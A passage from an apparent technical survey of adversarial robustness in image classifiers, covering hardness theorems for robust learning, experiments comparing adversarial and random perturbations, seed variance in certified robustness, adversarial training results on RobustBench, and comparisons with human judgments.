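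The task that Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn construct is also easy to learn without robustness, since a linear classifier is enough. They prove that robust learning is hard in the statistical query model. In this model, the learner has no access to individual examples. Instead, each query returns the average of a chosen function over the data distribution, with a small error. Many standard methods fit the model, including stochastic gradient descent. Learning the task robustly takes a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even for small perturbations and even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small. A classifier that withstands much larger perturbations exists, and polynomially many examples are enough to determine one.

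In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replace the restriction to statistical queries with a standard cryptographic assumption. They construct a task for which a classifier exists that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs, but no efficient algorithm can learn the task if the assumption holds.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove a limit that holds even with unlimited computing time. Their Theorem 3.4 assumes that an algorithm can read the training inputs to any precision it requests, but never exactly. Suppose the widths $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$ of the hidden layers are fixed and there are at least $3(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)$ training examples. Then for any randomised algorithm and any $p < 1/2$, there are training sets on which some network minimises the cost, but the algorithm fails with probability above $p$ to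 approximate any such network's outputs on the training examples. So no algorithm can guarantee a success rate above one half on all training sets.

The proof uses the points on the alternating line, where the second coordinate is $\delta$ for label 1 and zero for label 0. Some network fits every label if $\delta$ is positive, however small, but if $\delta$ is zero, every network of these dimensions is off by at least 1/2 on some example. The correct output therefore jumps at $\delta = 0$, but an algorithm that has read finitely many digits cannot distinguish zero from a small enough positive number.

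For three hidden layers of 100 units, the theorem requires about 3.1 million examples, far fewer than the $4 \times 10^{18}$ that the fixed-size theorem requires. It does not apply to ordinary digital images, because their brightness values come in whole steps, which a program can read exactly. It also does not concern stable networks, since the network that fits the labels when $\delta$ is tiny may be the unstable one that relies on the second coordinate. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić leave open whether algorithms can compute the stable networks of varying size that their other theorem proves to exist.

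| Result | What the algorithm may use | What it cannot do | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gourdeau and colleagues | Examples and polynomial time | Learn the padded task robustly | Some ordinary learning problem is hard |
| Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | A subexponential number of statistical queries | Learn robustly where a linear classifier is accurate | None |
| Bubeck, Lee and colleagues | Examples and polynomial time | Learn a task that has a very robust classifier | A standard cryptographic one |
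| Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić | Inputs to any finite precision and unlimited time | Reliably compute the outputs of a best-fitting network | None |

All four results concern constructed tasks. They prove that computation can be the obstacle to stability, but not that it is the obstacle when classifying photographs.

### An algorithm for Gaussian data

In November 2026, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, gave an algorithm with guarantees for both accuracy and stability when the inputs have a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and the labels are arbitrary. They compare the algorithm with all classifiers that have at most a fraction $Kr$ of inputs within distance $r$ of the decision boundary, for every $r$. $K = 0.8$ is enough for a linear classifier, and $K$ is at most of order $m$ for a combination of $m$ linear classifiers.

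For a chosen $r$, the algorithm finds a classifier whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest in this comparison class, and which is unstable at radius $r$ on a share of inputs of order $Kr$. The time this takes grows with the dimension as

$$d^{\,\tilde O\left(\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\frac{K^2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)},$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. When $Kr$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$, the exponent is about $K^2/\varepsilon^2$. This matches the statistical-query lower bound for learning the same class without any stability requirement, up to logarithms in the exponent. In this setting, stability adds little to the cost of computation.

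Earlier methods fitted a polynomial to the labels and classified inputs by its sign, which could put the boundary close to a large share of inputs. Finding a polynomial's largest value within distance $r$ of an input is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues avoid that calculation by fitting a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with an extra coordinate $a$ and requiring $Q$ to change at least as fast with $a$ as in any direction of $x$. For every $y$ within distance $r$ of $x$, $Q(y,0)$ then lies between $Q(x,-r)$ and $Q(x,r)$. If the classifier compares $Q(x,0)$ with a random threshold, the label near $x$ can change only if the threshold falls in that interval, so the algorithm keeps the intervals short on average. (The full method relaxes the requirement slightly and smooths the polynomial.) They credit the idea of the extra coordinate to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

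The algorithm is far from practical. With $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the main term of its running time is $d^{100}$, or about $10^{349}$, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

Other assumptions lead to a less favourable result. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) assumes smoothness and margin conditions and finds that some loss of accuracy under attack is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that knows the distribution. For some attack sizes, a method with the best possible worst-case rate for ordinary accuracy must have a suboptimal rate under attack.

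Lange and colleagues also explain why their guarantee needs an assumption about the distribution. Suppose exponentially many points are all far apart, as in an error-correcting code, and are labelled arbitrarily. A stable classifier exists for every such labelling, but a sample gives no information about the labels of points outside it, so learning can take exponentially many examples. This is consistent with the theorem of Montasser and colleagues, because the class of all stable classifiers includes one for every labelling of these points and therefore has an enormous VC dimension. So even when a stable classifier exists, distribution-free learning from a feasible sample also requires a limited class that contains it.

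An existing classifier can be repaired for every distribution, but with a smaller guaranteed radius. Lange and colleagues describe a newly announced method, testable sanitization, which takes a classifier that is supposed to be stable on most inputs and either rejects it or returns a similar one that is stable on most inputs. The radius shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 for $d = 3{,}072$. Without assumptions about the distribution, this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors.

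## What tests on trained image classifiers show

The learning theorems show what some method could achieve, not what ordinary training produces. Experiments on image classifiers can show whether a trained network is unstable at most inputs, as the results on concentration and gradient training suggest, or only at a few that a test set misses. They can also show whether almost every small change to an unstable input flips its label, as at the vertices of the cube, or almost none does.

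### Attacks and random noise on the same images

Sutton and colleagues compared chosen and random changes to the same images. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a German traffic-sign dataset into two-class problems, one for each pair of classes. CIFAR-10's ten classes give 45 pairs, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each pair they trained a separate convolutional network without any defence against chosen changes. The CIFAR-10 networks had about 1.3 million parameters each. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, which choose among 1,000 classes.

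To attack each correctly classified image, the researchers computed the direction in which the training loss rises fastest. They tried 256 step lengths between 0 and 5 in that direction and recorded the shortest one that flipped the label. They then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball with a radius 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if any of these changes flipped its label.

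The table gives their results on test images. For the three smaller datasets, each figure is the median over pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Correctly classified images that the attack flipped | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
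| Of those, flipped by noise up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Up to 5 times as long | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | – | – |
| Up to 10 times as long | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The successful attacks on CIFAR-10 were short, with average lengths from 0.35 for cats and dogs to 1.47 for cars and horses. By comparison, a uniform mid-grey picture has a length of 27.7. The attack flipped between 70 per cent of test images, for frogs and ships, and 99.8 per cent, for cats and dogs. Since the attack tries only one direction per image, these figures are lower limits on the share of images that are vulnerable. Many of the Fashion MNIST images that the attack did not flip may be vulnerable in some other direction.

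An adversarial change of length 1.94 was enough to make the network label one picture of a cat "aeroplane". Of 2,000 random changes about ten times as long, which left the picture hard to recognise, only 83 had the same effect. For a picture of an aeroplane, an adversarial change of length 0.39 changed the label, but only 4 of 2,000 longer random changes did.

These networks are therefore unstable at most inputs, but only in a few directions around each one. The concentration theorems and the theorems on random weights and gradient training predict this combination. In the unstable network on the cube, by contrast, almost any small step from a vertex flips the label.

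### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance $t$. Draw a random step uniformly from a ball of radius $r \ge t$ in $n$ dimensions. Sutton and colleagues prove that the step crosses the boundary with probability at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{t^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

In the proof, the steps that cross the boundary form a cap of the ball, and this cap fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{r^2-t^2}$. Dividing the volume of that half-ball by the volume of the full ball gives the bound. The proof does not depend on how the data are distributed.

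For a CIFAR-10 image, $n = 3{,}072$. Random noise with a length twice the distance to a flat boundary crosses it with a probability below one in $10^{192}$, and noise with a length ten times the distance crosses it at most about once in ten million draws. If every boundary were flat and exactly as far away as the attack indicated, 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's length would flip at most about 0.02 per cent of images, but the measured share was about 41 per cent.

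One likely reason is that the attack overestimates the distance to the boundary, because its direction may not be the shortest route. A random step of length $r$ usually moves about $r/55$ along any fixed direction, and the largest of 2,000 such movements is typically 3.4 times that. When $r$ is ten times the attack's length, there is therefore an even chance that at least one of the 2,000 steps crosses a flat boundary at 0.6 times the attack's length. When $r$ is only twice the attack's length, the boundary would have to be about eight times closer than the attack indicated, which is presumably rare. For ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 coordinates, it would have to be about eleven times closer even with the longest noise, and noise flipped very few of those pictures. Boundaries that curve towards the image could also explain the results, and the experiments do not distinguish between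 the two explanations.

Sutton and colleagues extend the argument to whole distributions with a simple model. Suppose each of two classes evenly fills a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the centres are 0.1 apart, and the classifier puts its boundary midway between the centres. Their bounds give the following figures.

- The classifier mislabels at most about two inputs in a million, even though the balls overlap.
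- A chosen change of length 0.1 can make it mislabel all but about two inputs in a million.
- A random change drawn from a ball of radius 0.1 does so for at most about 3 inputs in 100,000.
- With probability at least 91 per cent, two random inputs of the same class share their attacks, in the sense that every change that pushes one of them more than 0.05 past the boundary also flips the other.

The last figure means that universal perturbations are common in this model. Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so the model illustrates how these properties can occur together but does not predict how often they do. Sutton and colleagues also prove versions for curved boundaries and more general distributions.

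### How a margin hides instability from noise

The unstable network on the cube has no margin at the vertices, so noise flips its label there almost every time. In 100 dimensions, moving every face of that network's boundary outward by half the noise radius $r$ gives $t = r/2$. By the same bound, a random step then crosses any given face with probability at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.75^{50}$. Since 100 faces meet near each vertex, the chance of crossing at least one is at most about 3 in 100,000. But a chosen step slightly longer than $r/2$ still flips the label at every vertex.

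Between these extremes, the chance falls quickly as the margin grows. Nearly every random step still flips the label when the margin is a tenth of the noise radius, but only about one in ten does when it is three-tenths. Like the trained networks, the cube with a moderate margin therefore has many vulnerable inputs but few harmful directions. It is extremely sensitive to noise only when the data lie on the boundary or very close to it.

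Sutton and colleagues confirm the role of the margin with a model that has none. A flat boundary cuts a ball of radius 1 in half, with one class on each side and no gap between them. When the dimension $n$ is high, nearly all the points lie within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the boundary. A random step of length $r$ moves a point about $r/\sqrt{n}$ towards or away from the boundary. As $n$ grows, both distances shrink at the same rate, so the chance that the step changes the point's class does not vanish. A direct calculation puts the limit of this chance at $\arctan(r)/\pi$, which is 25 per cent for $r = 1$ and 3 per cent for $r = 0.1$.

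If the two halves are instead moved 0.1 apart, every input has a margin of at least 0.05. In 10,000 dimensions, random noise of length 0.1 then flips a label less than once in $10^{600}$ draws. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests don't reveal the vulnerability because there is a margin between typical data and the boundary.

A noise test can still rule out a nearby boundary, but only within a distance much shorter than the length of the noise. If 2,000 random steps of length $r$ leave a CIFAR-10 image's label unchanged, they rule out a flat boundary within about $0.05r$ of the image, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling one out within distance 1 would take noise of length about 20, which would ruin the picture.

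Training with random noise also protects poorly against attacks, for the same reason. Sutton and colleagues retrained their networks for nine CIFAR-10 pairs with noise added to every image. With the weakest noise, up to 0.1 per coordinate, the median share of images that the attack flipped rose from 90.0 to 95.3 per cent, and the average successful attack became shorter in all nine pairs. Stronger noise may have removed some of the shortest attacks, but it also greatly reduced accuracy.

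### Equally accurate networks from different random seeds

The cube theorem proves that two networks with the same architecture and no errors can differ greatly in stability. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether something similar happens in practice. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes training's random choices, such as the starting weights. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4 per cent test accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, on 100 test images per network, with five minutes to prove that no change to an image within a given radius could alter its label.

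The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. For changes of up to 0.007 per coordinate, the program certified 54.3 per cent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points.

These figures may overstate the differences in stability, because an uncertified image is not necessarily unstable. The average certified share fell from 81.6 to 22.3 per cent as the radius rose from 0.006 to 0.008. It would be odd if nearly 60 per cent of the images had margins in such a narrow range, and both radii are far smaller than those experimenters usually use to attack MNIST. More likely, the program ran out of time on many images, and some networks were harder to verify than others. Attacks on the same networks would help to distinguish differences in stability from differences in how hard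 the networks were to verify, but Le and Cao report none.

They also trained ten networks to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii, and 11.8 at the largest. With 100 images, we would expect a standard deviation of up to 5 points even if every network had the same, independent chance of passing on each image. The variation at the five smaller radii is therefore weak evidence that the seeds matter.

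The MNIST differences are too large for that explanation. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31. Training time may account for part of the MNIST result. Training stopped when each network reached the target accuracy, and von Berg and colleagues found that extra passes through the data increase the margin even after the network labels the data correctly.

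Choosing the seed with the best certified result is reasonable if a fresh set of images confirms the choice, and the MNIST correlations suggest that it often would. In that case, Le and Cao go too far in calling the practice unsound. Their warning about published comparisons is better founded. In 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness, the largest gain in each ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. However, Le and Cao trained their networks without any defence, and networks trained for certification may vary less between seeds.

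### Adversarial training in practice

None of these networks had training against chosen perturbations. In its usual form for CIFAR-10, adversarial training looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $L$ is the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. To approximate the inner maximum, the computer starts from a random change and takes ten steps. Each step moves every coordinate by 2/255 in whichever direction increases the loss, then pulls any coordinate that has moved too far back to the limit of 8/255. The network then learns from the altered image. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, this makes each training step about nine times as expensive as usual. Many systems also use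 a loss called TRADES, which balances performance on altered and unaltered images.

Adversarial training also benefits from far more data than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. It classified 74 per cent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

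The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category as of July 2026.

| Dataset and largest change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
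| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted.

Classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 have become much more accurate under attack. In the 2019 comparison by Mahloujifar and colleagues, the best network classified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 baseline at 43.2 per cent and a leading 2023 network at 70.7 per cent. The 2024 record of 75.3 per cent is not far below the 82 per cent that Zhang and Evans estimated concentration would allow if errors fall on ambiguous pictures. A better search could raise that estimate.

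Bunzel found that robust networks were on average less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and by 8.5 points on ImageNet. Part of that difference may be due to the training methods of the time, since the gap between robust networks and the best ordinary ones has narrowed in recent years. But no network in the comparison both resists attacks and matches the accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

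### What can be proved about trained networks

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a network's classification is correct and provably stable, is a lower limit. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the following results for their networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose stability can be certified without searching for attacks.

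| Dataset | Certified $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the radius of 0.14, a comparable CIFAR-10 network from 2021 had a certified accuracy of 61.4 per cent. Part of the gain comes from synthetic training images. Without them, the best result by Hu and colleagues was 73.2 per cent. Widening the network also helped. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, while doubling a network's depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference.

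Randomised smoothing does better on ImageNet, where Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 70 per cent of images at about the same radius, 0.14. But its certificates hold only with high probability and take far more computation per image.

The certified radii are small compared with the changes that the leaderboard attacks allow. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, about twelve times the radius of 0.14. In tests by Sutton and colleagues, a simple attack usually needed a change longer than 0.14 to fool even undefended networks. Much of the benefit of certification at that radius is therefore the proof of robustness.

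### Comparisons with people

The benchmark assumes that an altered image keeps its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by showing people the altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that about 10 per cent of all attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90 per cent on the benchmark. Since the network failed on 26 per cent, perhaps two in five of its recorded failures were on such images, where a changed answer may be correct. The prediction-change and error-region definitions therefore differ more for tiny pictures and changes of 8/255 than for ordinary photographs.

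Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. This estimate extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest training run and assumes that the methods stay the same. It is better evidence that scaling up the same system is impractical than that 90 per cent is a fixed limit.

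A network can resist small changes and still classify unusual pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels. Each of the four networks tested matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85 per cent of the time.

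The average of about 50 per cent follows from the design, because whenever two networks disagree about a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the person. None of the four did much better than the others, which the design did not guarantee. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The result does not contradict the networks' measured stability, because the pictures were not slightly altered photographs. But it means that robust accuracy, which describes a network's behaviour close to ordinary photographs, may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

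### Claims of inevitability after a decade of progress

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues could fool every network they studied on every image they tried. By 2024, the best CIFAR-10 network withstood AutoAttack on three-quarters of the test images, and by 2026 another network was provably stable within a small radius of 0.14 on more than four-fifths of them. The claim that any neural network must be unstable at most photographs is therefore false for CIFAR-10 at that radius, and probably also at the larger radius used with AutoAttack.

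This progress does not contradict any of the impossibility theorems. The concentration theorems assume data more spread out than photographs, and the fixed-size theorem guarantees only that some points are unstable, for a distribution that photographs do not follow. The gains from larger networks are consistent with the law of robustness, although they coincided with more data and better training methods.

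The evidence better supports the narrower claim that training without a defence usually produces image classifiers that are unstable at most inputs. The networks that Sutton and colleagues tested, including two widely used ImageNet networks, support this claim directly. It is not yet known whether a classifier can be as accurate as the best ordinary networks and also stable at the usual attack radii. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network misclassifies 6.4 per cent of unaltered images, compared with 0.5 per cent for the best ordinary network, and AutoAttack still changes the robust network's label for about one in five of the images that network classifies correctly.
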